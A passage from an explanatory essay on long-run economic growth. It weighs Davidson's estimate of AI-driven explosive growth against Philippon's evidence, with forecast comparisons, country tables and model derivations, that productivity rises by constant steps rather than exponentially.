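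Davidson's estimate of about 28% for explosive growth comes mostly from multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance of a "virtual worker" by 2080 at 45%, meaning AI that can do any task that a top human worker could do remotely. Given such AI, he put the chance that the economy would tend towards explosive growth at 80%, and the chance that no unforeseen obstacle would prevent it at 75%. The product is 27%, and the remainder is a small chance of explosive growth without such AI. The 45% estimate dates from 2021 and does not depend on growth theory. Someone who is certain that virtual workers will arrive by 2080, but otherwise agrees with Davidson, would put the chance of explosive growth at 60%.

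Davidson's 80% estimate depends mostly on accepting that ideas drive growth and that AI can replace people in finding them. He also lowered it somewhat because models of the present economy may not apply to one in which machines do all the work.

Experts on growth expected much slower growth. In a survey that Christensen published in 2018, their average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was about 2.1% a year, and none of them thought there was a 10% chance of more than 6%. Davidson objects that the survey gave them data only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI. The objection is fair, but economists who had considered AI could also have been sceptical, as some of Davidson's reviewers were.

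### The economists' reservations

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed a draft, thought 30% growth very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. He wrote that the more technologies improve, "the more we are left struggling with what those technologies don't do" (quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*).

He also questioned the use of ratios. An increase from 0.3% to 3% is tenfold, but if early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. This is the same dispute between steps and percentages, applied to the growth rate itself. Davidson replies that people in 1750, when growth had never exceeded 0.3%, would have ruled out 3% if they had been equally cautious. His reply rebuts the claim that 30% growth is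 impossible because it has never happened, but it gives us little reason to expect such growth.

Jones then pointed out that 30% growth would raise income per person a thousandfold in 26 years. American income is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so this increase would be ten times as large as all past progress. Companies would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and people with old equipment or skills would resist. Davidson answered that much of the increase could come from goods that already exist. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to that level would raise output a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% growth.

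Another reviewer found this comparison unconvincing. Jeff Bezos may be 60,000 times as rich as an ordinary professional, but he does not own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. The very rich invest most of their income, and much of what they buy is valuable because it takes so much human work, like a suit made from hand-spun yarn. As AI makes some goods cheap, people would spend more of their money on things it cannot improve, and these would hold down overall growth. The reviewer accepted, however, that billions of poorer people could buy far more ordinary goods before this happened.

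The same reviewer put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%, but the chance of explosive growth in output at about zero. The reviewer argued that if wages doubled every seven years, people could retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week, and output might not rise at all. This seems right if people still do the work. It is much less convincing if machines do it, because output no longer falls when people work less. Output would stop growing only if people also stopped investing in new machines, and a few countries or companies that kept investing would be enough to keep it growing.

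Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, was more sympathetic, though he called the answers to such questions "necessarily tentative, speculative and uncertain". He suggested that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it trades with grows more slowly. Whether that counts as explosive growth would depend on how statisticians value what AI systems produce for one another. Understanding AI later found that experts on both sides disagreed less than expected. Many doubted the 30% figure, but they broadly agreed that human-level AI would have a large economic effect.

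### Where TFP enters the forecasts

The assumption that technology grows by a constant percentage appears mainly in forecasts of ordinary growth. Most of the projections to 2100 that Davidson examined extend the recent growth rate of technology or TFP in the leading economies, and they typically put growth in output per person at 1% to 3% a year. If TFP rises by a constant amount each year, these projections are too high. Roodman's curve does not include TFP, because it is fitted to output alone.

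In the models with a loop, TFP growth depends on λ and φ. Suppose that TFP has risen in equal steps because φ is 0 and effective research effort has hardly changed. Kremer's condition for accelerating growth then becomes λ > m. With λ = 1, it holds for any land share m below 100%. The loop keeps adding people or machines to look for ideas, so the steps in TFP get larger.

Now suppose the steps have stayed equal because λ is 0. Adding researchers, human or artificial, then produces no more ideas, and the condition fails for any φ below 1. With heavy duplication of research, at λ = 0.29 and φ = 0, growth speeds up only if land and other fixed inputs have a share below 29%.

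A straight line in past TFP is compatible with each of these cases, so it cannot refute the forecasts by itself. Refuting them would require showing that the yearly increase in TFP would stay the same even if research effort rose enormously. Erdil and colleagues' difficulty in finding any effect of research effort is therefore a more serious problem for the loop than the straight line. Even without the loop, output could still grow quickly if machines did all the work and built more machines, because such growth depends on the level of technology as well as its growth.

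Davidson has another reason not to rely on TFP for the whole economy. How cheaply companies can make and run AI systems may matter most, and φ seems to be much higher in computing than elsewhere, at about 0.8 for chips and 0.85 for machine-learning software. In a simple model, a positive φ in computing is enough for the number of AI systems to grow super-exponentially, and these systems then speed up research everywhere else, even where φ is negative.

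But these values depend on how one measures computing, just as linear growth depends on whether one measures A or Z. Davidson's argument works if the number of AI workers a given budget can run rises in proportion to the performance of chips and software. If it rises only with the fifth root of performance, a φ of 0.8 for chips becomes a φ of 0 for AI workers, and the simple model no longer implies explosive growth.

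## 2022: the evidence that productivity rises by constant steps

Philippon presented his evidence that TFP rises by constant steps in a working paper in April 2022, which he revised in May. Most of the evidence comes from comparing forecasts. He fits the additive and multiplicative models to data up to a certain year, uses each to forecast TFP in the following years, and checks which forecast was closer to what happened.

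### A forecast from 1983

The simplest test is to fit both models to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and compare their predictions for 1984 to 2019. The multiplicative model assumes constant percentage growth, so it extends a straight line fitted to the logarithm of TFP. The additive model assumes constant steps, so it extends a straight line fitted to TFP itself. In the data of Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, the additive forecast stays close to actual TFP for all 36 years, apart from some medium-term deviations, while the multiplicative forecast rises far above it. Fernald's data for American business, with the contribution of education added back in, give virtually the same result. If TFP is set to 1 in 1947, the yearly step over the whole period is about 0.0245 in the Bergeaud data and 0.0276 in the Fernald data.

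George could not have seen this coming in 1983, because both models fit the first half about equally well. A calculation with made-up data shows why. Suppose TFP had followed a perfectly straight line with steps of 0.0245, and George had fitted his exponential to the years up to 1983:

| Year | Straight line | George's exponential | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 1.00 | 1.04 | +4% |
| 1965 | 1.44 | 1.42 | −2% |
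| 1983 | 1.88 | 1.94 | +3% |
| 1993 | 2.13 | 2.30 | +8% |
| 2003 | 2.37 | 2.74 | +16% |
| 2019 | 2.76 | 3.62 | +31% |

Up to 1983 his curve is never off by more than 4%. Real TFP growth varies by more than a percentage point from year to year, so a few good or bad years in a row would hide gaps of this size. After 1983 the errors are all in the same direction and keep growing.

Philippon makes the same point with 130 years of American income per person. An exponential and a quadratic curve both look like good fits, and R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is only 1% higher for the quadratic. But by the end of the period, when actual income is about $60,000, the exponential is off by about $8,000. This error looks small on the logarithmic scale that textbooks use.

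The 1983 test is close to a single observation, because all of George's errors come from one estimate of one growth rate, which he made after the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. An exponential forecaster who updated the growth rate along the way might have done much better.

### Forecasts that learn from new data

Philippon therefore also lets both forecasters revise their estimates every year, starting in 1900. Daniela's rule is

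new estimate of b = (1 − ζ) × old estimate + ζ × latest step

George does the same with the growth rate g. The smoothing parameter ζ sets how quickly they learn. At ζ = 0.05, the estimate responds to the latest year about as strongly as a 20-year average, and an observation loses half its weight after about 14 years. At ζ = 0.1, the estimate responds about as strongly as a ten-year average, and an observation loses half its weight after about 7 years. Philippon mostly uses 0.05. He chose these values because he thinks productivity trends change over decades, and he reports both to avoid suspicion of tuning the method. A value of 0.055 would have minimised the ten-year errors for the United States.

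Each year the two forecasters then predict TFP ten years ahead:

Daniela: A + 10b

George: A (1 + g)^10

Suppose TFP is 4 and has recently risen by 0.06 per step, or 1.5% of its current level. Daniela predicts 4.60 after ten more steps. If George also uses 1.5%, he predicts 4.64, only slightly more. But if TFP has been rising in equal steps, its growth rate was higher in the past, and George's average includes those years. If that average is 2%, he predicts 4.88. Much of his disadvantage comes from using outdated growth rates, and compounding adds to it.

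To score the forecasts, Philippon squares the errors, averages them, takes the square root and divides by the average level of TFP. An error of .10 is therefore 10% of average TFP. For the United States from 1890 to 2019, in the Bergeaud data, the results are:

| Smoothing parameter and horizon | Additive error | Multiplicative error | Multiplicative error is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, ten years | .086 | .107 | 24% |
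| 0.05, twenty years | .145 | .209 | 44% |
| 0.1, ten years | .090 | .114 | 27% |
| 0.1, twenty years | .147 | .237 | 61% |

The additive model has smaller errors in every comparison, and its advantage is larger at the longer horizon, where curvature matters more. Its errors are still sizeable, partly because neither model could predict the jump in the size of the steps around 1930. In a June 2023 version, Philippon repeated the exercise for 1947 to 2019 alone. With ζ = 0.05, the additive model's error was .047 at ten years and .069 at twenty, compared with .064 and .112 for the multiplicative model.

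To test whether the additive model could have won by luck, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which TFP grows exponentially, by 1.36% a year on average, with random variation as large as in the American data. The additive model still won the ten-year comparison in about a quarter of them, which confirms that the two models are hard to tell apart. But it won by more than 1.5 percentage points, roughly its actual margin, in only 98 histories, or 2%. Growth slowed in the second half of 2,495 histories, including all 98 of these, so the chance given a slowdown is about 4%.

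These figures make a strictly constant growth rate look unlikely, though they are less decisive than they seem. The actual margin is 1.6 points at ζ = 0.05 but slightly under 1.4 at ζ = 0.1, which would miss the cut-off. The simulations also assume that growth varies only by chance from year to year around a fixed rate. If the underlying rate can drift, long slowdowns are more common, and the additive model would outperform the multiplicative model by a wide margin more often. Philippon rejects counting only the simulations with a slowdown as large as the real one, because the additive model predicts exactly that shape of slowdown, so the test would assume what it is meant to examine.

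### Slower growth and smaller swings

Economists have long tried to explain why American productivity growth has slowed since the early post-war decades. If TFP rises by constant steps, its percentage growth rate has to fall over time, and Philippon concludes that the apparent slowdown comes from a badly chosen benchmark. This explanation covers the long decline but not shorter swings, such as the weak years of the late 1970s and the recovery in the late 1980s.

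The additive model also explains why TFP growth became less volatile. Before the Second World War, the yearly growth rate of American TFP had a standard deviation of 4.9%. Since the war it has been 1.5%, with a further decline after 1980 that economists call the great moderation. But the yearly steps, measured in units of the 1890 level, had a standard deviation of 0.13 before the war and 0.11 since, and the difference is not statistically significant. A shock of 0.1, like a step of that size, is 10% of TFP when TFP is 1 but only 1.25% when it is 8, roughly the level in 2019.

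Philippon checks this by measuring the gap between each year's change and its forecast. For growth rates, the gap averages about 2.5 percentage points over the whole period and shrinks by 1.8 points every 50 years. For steps, it shrinks by only about 10% of its average every 50 years, which could easily be chance.

Philippon did not design the additive model to explain volatility, which makes this a neat result, but it relies on old statistics. Christina Romer argued in 1986 that historical unemployment figures exaggerate how unstable the economy used to be. If early TFP figures have the same flaw, the true steps may have been steadier before the war than after it, and the match would be partly a coincidence. The flaw would not affect the rolling forecasts, which are scored only on the predicted level, but it would affect the later likelihood tests, which also score how well each model describes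 the noise.

### Do steps get larger as TFP rises?

David Weil, an economist at Brown University, was not convinced that productivity rises by constant steps. In the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, he gave the example of an invention that makes everyone 5% more productive and so gives next year's inventor a better lab. Weil accepted that the linear model may fit the data well, but saw no reason for the pace of invention to be fixed, since the difficulty of the science and the amount of research both vary.

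If better labs matter as much as the multiplicative model requires, then steps should get larger in proportion to the level of TFP. In a version of January 2023, Philippon tested this with an equation that contains both models:

A(t+10) − A(t) = 10b + [(1 + g)^10 − 1] A(t) + error

If growth is purely additive, g is zero, and if it is purely multiplicative, b is zero. In the post-war Bergeaud data, b comes out at 0.024 and g at 0.0%, with a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. A growth rate of 1.4%, the post-war average, lies far outside that range. He also estimated a version that allows for cases in between:

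[A(t+10) − A(t)] / 10 = b A(t)^φ + error

Here the estimated φ is 0.01 in the Bergeaud data and −0.16 in the Fernald data, with a standard error of 0.16 in both. These estimates comfortably rule out φ = 1, and probably φ = 0.5 as well. The regressions use 63 ten-year windows, but the windows overlap and cover only about seven separate decades, so I would not rely on the second decimal place.

The φ in this equation also differs from the spillover exponent in Jones's idea production function, because the equation leaves out research effort. If the post-war rise in research effort made the steps larger, the true spillover exponent is negative, which means the growing difficulty of research outweighs the benefit of Weil's better lab.

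Philippon replies to arguments like Weil's that one invention can help with another without producing exponential growth. A microscope helps researchers find new molecules, and the molecules improve people's health, but the chain ends there. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would have to help build better microscopes, and so on indefinitely. He regards computer chips as an intermediate case, with growth faster than linear but slower than exponential. In the newspaper interview, he accepted that a factory in which each generation of robots builds a better one would grow exponentially, and called it a rare exception.

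### Which version of TFP is linear?

These results depend on the definition of TFP. A straight line in one measure is a curve in another, so Philippon tried several definitions on the Fernald data for 1947 to 2019. He calculated the yearly change in each measure and regressed it on the year. If a measure follows a straight line, its yearly change should have no trend. The table shows the yearly change at the start and end of each trend line, in percent of the 1947 level. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means the trend is unlikely to be chance.

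| Measure | Yearly change in 1947 | Yearly change in 2019 | t-statistic of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline TFP, net of education: growth rate | 2.2% | 0.4% | −3.3 |
| Headline TFP, net of education: steps | 2.6 | 1.6 | −1.1 |
| TFP including education: steps | 2.8 | 2.7 | −0.1 |
| Labour-augmenting, net of education: steps | 4.3 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| Labour-augmenting, including education: steps | 4.4 | 7.1 | +1.1 |

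The growth rate in the first row is the textbook measure, and its decline is the familiar slowdown. Measuring growth in steps removes much of the decline but not all of it. Fernald's headline series rose to about two and a half times its starting level, so constant steps would have cut its growth rate to about 40% of the initial rate, but the trend line falls to about a sixth. After removing the effect of schooling, growth in American technology has therefore been somewhat slower than linear.

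Productivity looks equally linear under two definitions. Philippon uses Hicks-neutral TFP, which includes the effect of education. The alternative is labour-augmenting technology Z, with education counted separately as an improvement in the quality of labour. He found no clear statistical reason to choose between them, and preferred the first because it matches the Bergeaud data and requires forecasting only one quantity instead of two. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a forecasting tool, but they are weaker support for the claim that new ideas add to knowledge rather than multiply it, since schooling accounts for part of the first measure's linearity.

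The test is also too imprecise to establish that growth is exactly linear. None of the trends in the size of the steps is statistically significant, even though the steps shrink by 40% in one measure and grow by 60% in another. The measures cannot all follow straight lines, because the labour-augmenting measure with education is TFP with education raised to the power 1.43. Seventy-two years of noisy data are enough to reject a constant growth rate, but not to rule out a fair range of curves gentler than an exponential.

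Tyler Cowen, who blogged about Philippon's paper in the month it appeared, also suggested that more innovation may now reach the economy inside things that companies buy. If a firm buys better software and statisticians record the improvement as additional capital, K rises and A does not. TFP could then grow more slowly than an exponential even if innovation kept growing exponentially. Cowen thought the paper took the concept of TFP too much for granted, but found it "worth a real ponder".

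### Twenty-three countries and the Asian miracles

Philippon used the Bergeaud data to repeat the rolling forecasts for 23 countries, mostly rich ones but also Chile and Mexico. From 1890 to 2019, with ζ = 0.05, the ten-year error averages .130 for the additive model and .171 for the multiplicative one. From 1950, the averages are .102 and .162. The additive model does better in all 23 countries. In a separate OECD dataset of 24 countries, which starts in 1985 or later, the two models nearly tie in many countries, as expected with such short series, but the multiplicative model never does better.

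In February 2026, Jones and colleagues weakened their claim from "every country" to "most". Their comparison of ten-year errors has one exception, which is Ireland in their text but Greece in their table. By July, they claimed strong evidence of additive growth only for the United States and described the international data as consistent with additive growth.

The two models should be easiest to tell apart in countries that grew very fast, because an exponential diverges from a straight line sooner when growth is faster. Taiwan's TFP rose from 0.2 in 1955 to 1 in 2017. A straight line between those points passes through 0.6 in 1986, and an exponential passes through 0.45. Philippon found that the additive forecasts fit Taiwan very well and that the multiplicative ones were far too high, whatever the smoothing parameter. Thailand's TFP also looks linear, as does Korea's in the OECD data. Jones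 and colleagues later confirmed the result for Korea and Taiwan with longer series. They could not decide between the models for China, because its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then rose strongly, and accelerated again between 2000 and 2010.

Other independent evidence concerns income rather than TFP. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared linear and exponential models of income per person in 18 mature economies between 1960 and 2013, and came to doubt that growth is exponential. Their result supports slower-than-exponential growth more than it supports constant steps in TFP, because capital accumulation should make income curve upwards even if TFP rises in a straight line.

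### The trouble with catching up

A commenter on the Roots of Progress review calls the evidence from fast-growing economies "highly misleading". Poor countries can copy technology from richer ones, but as they catch up there is less left to copy, so their growth slows. A linear model will then fit them better than an exponential one even if the leading countries grow exponentially.

Suppose, for example, that the leading country's TFP starts at 1 and grows by 1.5% a year. A follower starts at 30% of the leader's level and closes 3% of the remaining relative gap every year. Its TFP goes from 0.30 to 0.83 after 20 years, 1.44 after 40 and 2.17 after 60. The gains in the three periods are 0.53, 0.60 and 0.73, so its path would look nearly straight on a chart. An exponential between the same end points would reach only 0.58 after 20 years. Daniela would probably beat George in this country,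 even though all its technology comes from a frontier that grows exponentially.

Philippon replies that catch-up growth is itself roughly linear, and suggests that the speed at which people learn to use new ideas may limit it, rather than the supply of ideas. He describes a simple model of imitation in which firms' productivity is spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. Each year the firms within a distance b of the bottom copy others and end up spread evenly over the rest of the range. This raises the bottom by b and the average by b/2 every year until the bottom gets close to the top. Catching up may well work this way, but the model doesn't answer the objection, because it would produce the same linear growth under any kind of frontier.

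I think the objection largely holds for Taiwan, Korea and Thailand, and for much of post-war Europe and Japan. The additive model's lead is often wider in other countries than in the United States, as we would expect from catching up alone. The 23 countries are also far from independent tests, because they share most of their technology. The case for linear growth at the frontier therefore depends mainly on the United States, where the additive model's lead is smaller but can't be explained by catching up.

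### Which countries slowed down after 1990

Measured in steps, countries differ in ways that growth rates partly conceal. Philippon compared average yearly steps before and after 1991, when the euro area's TFP was at its highest relative to America's. All figures are in units of American TFP in 1947:

| | 1947–1990 | 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | .023 | .027 |
| Denmark | .026 | .026 |
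| Sweden | .022 | .028 |
| Euro area | .037 | .016 |
| Japan | .029 | .012 |

The steps in TFP have stayed the same size or grown slightly in the United States, Denmark and Sweden, but have shrunk by more than half in the euro area and Japan. Philippon argues that this difference leaves more room for national policy as an explanation. By the exponential standard, growth has fallen short in all of these economies, which suggests a worldwide cause. Growth rates also make the gap between countries look smaller. Denmark's recent step is about 60% larger than the euro area's, but its TFP was also 13% higher in 2019, so its growth rate is only about 45% higher.

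The end of catching up cannot fully explain the European and Japanese figures. A country that reaches the frontier should slow to the frontier's pace, but these economies fell well below it. Splitting the data at the euro area's best year makes the contrast look as sharp as possible, but the gap with the American step after 1990 is so large that another date probably wouldn't remove it.

The same table shows that the steps are not always constant. In the euro area and Japan they shrank by more than half, so TFP there grew more slowly than linearly. The additive model still does better than the multiplicative one in these countries, probably because it overestimates later TFP by less.

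## 2022 and 2023: what constant steps imply for income per person

If TFP rises by the same amount every year, income per person rises by slightly more each year than the year before. Higher TFP raises income by making every machine more productive. People who save a fixed share of their income can then buy more machines, which raises income again. Philippon derived this result in 2022 by putting constant TFP steps into Solow's model.

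### From TFP to income

The model keeps Solow's production function and his equation for capital, dK/dt = s Y − δ K, but technology rises by a constant step, dA/dt = b. Hours of work, L, and the population both grow at the rate n, so hours per person stay fixed and income per person grows as fast as output per hour.

Labour-augmenting technology Z equals A^(1/(1−α)). When A rises by b a year, Z grows at the rate

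g_Z = b / [(1−α) A]

Z times L is the number of effective workers. Capital per effective worker, κ = K/(Z L), changes according to

dκ/dt = s κ^α − (δ + n + g_Z) κ

The first term is investment. The second is the investment that would just keep κ constant, by replacing worn-out machines and equipping both the new workers and the extra effective workers that better technology creates. In the multiplicative model g_Z is constant, so κ settles at a fixed value. In the additive model b/A shrinks as A rises, so keeping up with technology takes less and less investment. κ therefore creeps upwards, towards the value at which the two terms balance with g_Z = 0:

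κ = [s/(δ + n)]^(1/(1−α))

The ratio of capital to output is κ^(1−α), so it tends to s/(δ + n).

Suppose again that people invest 20% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and the labour force grows by 1% a year. If Z grows by 1.3% a year, roughly the current American rate on Philippon's figures, the ratio of capital to output settles at 0.2/0.073, or 2.7 years of output. As the growth of Z fades, the ratio rises towards 0.2/0.06, or 3.3. The economy reaches balanced growth only in that limit, but it is always close to it, because capital closes half of any gap to its current target in about 14 years, while the target takes more than a century to rise from 2.7 to 3.0.

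Income per person, y, is

y = Z (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

The rise in the capital-output ratio from 2.7 to 3.3 adds about 9% to income, once. All further growth comes from Z, so in the long run y is proportional to

(A(0) + b t)^(1/(1−α))

At a capital share of 0.3, income per person is proportional to A^1.43, so it grows somewhat faster than a straight line and far more slowly than an exponential. The yearly gain is proportional to A^0.43 and rises without limit, but the growth rate is 1.43 b/A and falls towards zero.

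If American TFP, measured from a base of 1 in 1947, rises by 0.0276 a year, it takes about 109 years to go from 3 to 6. This doubling multiplies income per person by 2^1.43, or about 2.7, and the slowly rising capital-output ratio adds roughly another 4%. Over the same period, growth in income per person falls from 1.3% a year to 0.66%.

### Straight lines and near-straight lines

If labour-augmenting technology Z grows linearly, income per person eventually rises by the same number of dollars each year. If Hicks-neutral TFP grows linearly, the yearly gain keeps rising. These results are easy to confuse, especially in Philippon's June 2023 version, whose theory section uses A for labour-augmenting technology and makes it linear to simplify the notation. Taken literally, this implies that consumption per person follows a straight line, whereas according to the abstract the gains keep growing.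 A footnote in the appendix explains that the Hicks-neutral residual is linear in the American data, so labour-augmenting technology curves upwards.

The table compares the two cases against exponential growth. In all three, income starts at 1 and initially grows by 1.31% a year, and the capital-output ratio stays constant.

| Years | Z linear: income | TFP linear: income | TFP linear: yearly gain | TFP linear: growth rate | Exponential: income |
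|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.013 | 1.31% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 0.015 | 0.90% | 1.93 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 2.54 | 0.017 | 0.68% | 3.72 |
| 200 | 3.63 | 4.44 | 0.021 | 0.46% | 13.9 |
| 400 | 6.26 | 9.07 | 0.025 | 0.28% | 192 |

After a century the two linear cases differ by only 10%, so the choice between them hardly matters for most forecasts. Both are far below the exponential case. The "ever increasing increments" in the abstract do grow, but very slowly. The yearly gain doubles only when TFP has risen fivefold, which would take about 440 years from today's American level, compared with 53 years under exponential growth at 1.31%.

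Philippon gives a much more optimistic description in the 2022 paper, writing that gains in labour productivity "increase with the square of the time horizon". This does not follow from his formula, in which the level of productivity rises with the power 1.43 and the yearly gain with the power 0.43. Over a long period, doubling the horizon makes the yearly gain about 35% larger, not four times as large. The gains would rise with the square only if the capital share were two thirds.

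Schooling also affects which case applies. If labour-augmenting technology, measured separately from education, grows linearly and schooling stops improving, income per person will settle on a straight line. Philippon also worries that future steps may be smaller than past ones, because some past growth came from a change that can happen only once. He cites an estimate by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues that 20 to 40% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1960 came from a better use of talent, as women and black men entered professions that had been largely closed to them.

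Groth and colleagues had already published a formula that covers both cases. If technology enters the production function of their learning-by-doing model with an exponent σ, the damping coefficient of income is

D = (1−α)(1−φ)/σ

and income rises as time to the power 1/D. With φ = 0, Hicks-neutral technology has σ = 1, which gives D = 0.7 and the power 1.43. Labour-augmenting technology has σ = 1−α, which gives D = 1 and a straight line.

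The formula also covers the case where TFP is only roughly linear. Jones and colleagues call the linear process a useful approximation and concede that they could not reject models with weaker curvature than an exponential. If φ were 0.2, for example, income would rise as time to the power 1.79. People would be noticeably richer after two centuries, but growth rates would still fall toward zero.

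### The test on output per hour

Philippon also checked the predicted curve against US output per hour. If firms buy machines until the last one just covers its cost, and the cost of using a machine stays constant, then (K/L)^(1−α) is proportional to TFP (A) and should also grow linearly. He fitted one line to TFP and another to this measure of capital for 1947 to 1983, extended both to 2019, and combined them through the production function. The resulting curve correctly predicted the long-run path of output per hour, while an exponential overshot it despite the advantage of being fitted directly to output per hour. The additive model implies a yearly gain of about $1,560 for a full-time worker around 2010.

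The test uses the same TFP data as the forecast from 1983, so its success is not independent of the forecast's. But it does show that capital grew about as much as linear TFP implies. The test also assumes a constant cost of capital, which is slightly inconsistent with the model's prediction that interest rates fall.

### Forecasts for 2060

Both versions of the model give a forecast for American output in 2060, with population held constant. Philippon starts from a TFP level of 3 in 2020 and takes the averages of the preceding 40 years, a step of 0.027 or a growth rate of 1.2%. He reports ranges of two standard errors on either side:

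| | Output in 2060, as a multiple of 2020 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steps | 1.59 | 1.42 to 1.76 |
| Constant percentage | about 2 | 1.6 to 2.6 |

These figures use a capital share of one third. With a share of 0.3, the additive forecast would be 1.55. Income per person grows by roughly 1.2% a year under the additive model and 1.8% under the multiplicative one.

Most of this difference, nearly three quarters, again comes from the exponential forecast's outdated starting growth rate rather than from compounding. A step of 0.027 at a level of 3 is growth of 0.9%, and an exponential forecast starting from that rate would be 1.71.

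Philippon thinks an exponential forecast is hard to use when its range is as wide as all of American output in 2020, about $21 trillion. The additive forecast's range is a third as wide, but a narrower range is better only if it still includes the actual outcome. Both ranges are based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past 40 years, so neither allows for a jump in the size of the steps like the one around 1930.

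### Why interest rates fall

So far people have saved a fixed share of their income. If they choose how much to save, constant steps also affect interest rates. The link is an equation that describes how people spread consumption over time:

r = ρ + γ g_c

Here r is the real interest rate on safe loans, g_c is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ is the rate of time preference, the discount people put on the future because it comes later. The parameter γ measures how much people dislike having plenty in some years and little in others. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, so persuading them to save takes a higher interest rate than if they expected to be only slightly richer.

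Under the additive model g_c falls towards zero, so r falls towards ρ. If ρ = 2% and γ = 2, the value of γ in Philippon's main simulations, the interest rate is 4.6% when consumption grows by 1.3% a year, 3.3% once growth has halved to 0.66%, and 2% in the limit. Cheaper borrowing leads firms to use more capital, and the capital-output ratio rises towards α/(ρ + δ), which is 4.3 with these numbers and 5% depreciation. This raises the level of income but does not sustain growth.

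Groth and colleagues found the same limit in their learning-by-doing model. Philippon accepts that any growth slower than exponential would lead to this limit, so we could not infer from falling interest rates that growth is linear. Falling rates are weak evidence even that growth is slower than exponential, because actual interest rates also respond to risk, ageing and government borrowing.

Long-term calculations are more sensitive to the choice of model than everyday decisions are. Philippon simulated an economy without growth in which TFP suddenly rises by 2% and people expect it to keep rising, either in equal steps or by 2% a year. Consumption immediately jumps by 4.3% if they expect equal steps and by 4.6% if they expect exponential growth. Short-term interest rates rise by 1.7 percentage points in both cases, but the 20-year rate rises by 2.7 points with equal steps and 3.2 with exponential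 growth. Households and central banks could therefore hold the wrong theory of growth for decades without behaving very differently, which helps explain how economists could use the exponential model for so long without trouble.

Pensions and climate policy depend on much longer horizons. With γ = 2, a fixed amount of climate damage a century from now counts about 2.1 times as much today under the additive path in the table as under the exponential one, because the people who suffer it have lower incomes. Philippon concludes that we should consider low discount rates and future generations who "will not be much richer" than we are when deciding how much to spend on preventing such damage. The direction is right, but "not much richer" understates the difference, since their income would be two and a half times ours.

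### Total output and the gaps between countries

Growth in income per person tends to zero, but growth in total output tends to the population growth rate, n, because total output is income per person times the number of people. If the population grows by 1% a year, total output grows by 2.3% at the start of the table, 1.7% after a century and 1% in the limit, which is still exponential growth. If the population shrinks, total output eventually shrinks too, even though income per person keeps rising. Because total output depends on the number of workers, linear TFP growth does not by itself rule out explosive growth.

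When countries have permanently different constant steps, the dollar gap between their incomes grows without limit, but the ratio levels off. Philippon writes that permanent differences in b lead to "infinitely increasing inequality" even though growth rates converge to zero everywhere. The inequality that increases infinitely is the dollar gap. Suppose the United States keeps its recent step of 0.027 and the euro area its step of 0.016. American TFP then tends towards 1.7 times the European level, and income per hour towards 2.1 times if both save equally. If their percentage growth rates differed permanently instead, the ratio would also grow without limit.

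### A model of innovation with constant steps

The derivation so far takes the yearly step b as given. In the 2023 versions, Philippon adds a model, adapted from Romer (1990), in which firms produce it. Firms make final goods from labour and N varieties of inputs. The inventor of each variety holds a permanent patent on it, sells it at a mark-up and earns a yearly profit π. This profit depends on market size but not on the number of other varieties. Output per worker is proportional to N.

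At any time there is a pool of M ideas for new varieties, and some cost more to develop than others. At a constant interest rate r, a patent is worth π/r, so firms develop every idea that costs less than this. If F(π/r) is the share of ideas cheap enough to develop, then

dN/dt = F(π/r) M

The type of growth depends on M. Suppose there are 1,000 varieties and 100 ideas a year, of which 20 are worth developing, so N grows by 2%. If the pool of ideas has also doubled by the time there are 2,000 varieties, firms develop 40 ideas a year and growth is still 2%. If the pool is still 100, they develop 20 and growth is 1%. Growth is therefore exponential if the pool is proportional to the number of varieties, and additive if the pool does not depend on that number. Philippon notes in the January 2023 version that cases in between are easy to produce by letting the pool grow less than proportionally.

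Textbook versions of Romer's model hide this assumption because they suppose an unlimited supply of ideas at a fixed cost. Philippon points out that, taken literally, this means someone could have invented the iPhone in 1900 and refrained only because it would have cost too much. A limited pool of ideas is clearly more realistic. Philippon sees no reason for its size to be proportional to N, but the model also gives no reason for it to stay exactly the same as varieties accumulate. His assumption of a constant pool is still less fragile than proportionality, because a small error makes growth only slightly nonlinear.

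The model also does not quite produce the linear TFP growth that Philippon found in the data. Output per worker is proportional to N, so when N grows linearly, income per person does too. But if the inputs are durable machines, as in Romer's original model, N is labour-augmenting technology and TFP is proportional to N^0.7, so TFP rises in shrinking steps. For TFP to grow linearly, the increase in N each period would have to be proportional to N^0.3, which means existing varieties would help somewhat with finding new ones.

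A more serious difficulty is that research consists largely of people's time, and wages rise in proportion to N. In Philippon's model, inventors pay for development with goods, and the cost of a given idea stays the same while the economy gets richer. If development instead took a fixed number of hours, its cost would rise with wages while the profit from a patent stayed the same, and firms would find fewer and fewer ideas worth developing. For this reason, technology eventually stops improving in Groth and colleagues' model when workers do the research, the population is constant and the discount rate is positive. Philippon's 2022 paper avoids the problem by assuming that a fixed share of people do research, whatever it pays. Endless linear growth therefore requires either that research uses mainly goods or that someone, such as a government, keeps paying for it.

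In the basic model, total research spending eventually becomes constant while output keeps growing, so its share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Philippon calls this an artefact of counting only the initial cost of each variety. If owners also have to spend a fixed amount each year to keep a variety relevant, the share settles at a positive level. Most research spending then eventually goes into maintaining old products, so the total would be a poor measure of the number of new ideas.

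### More people and the same steps

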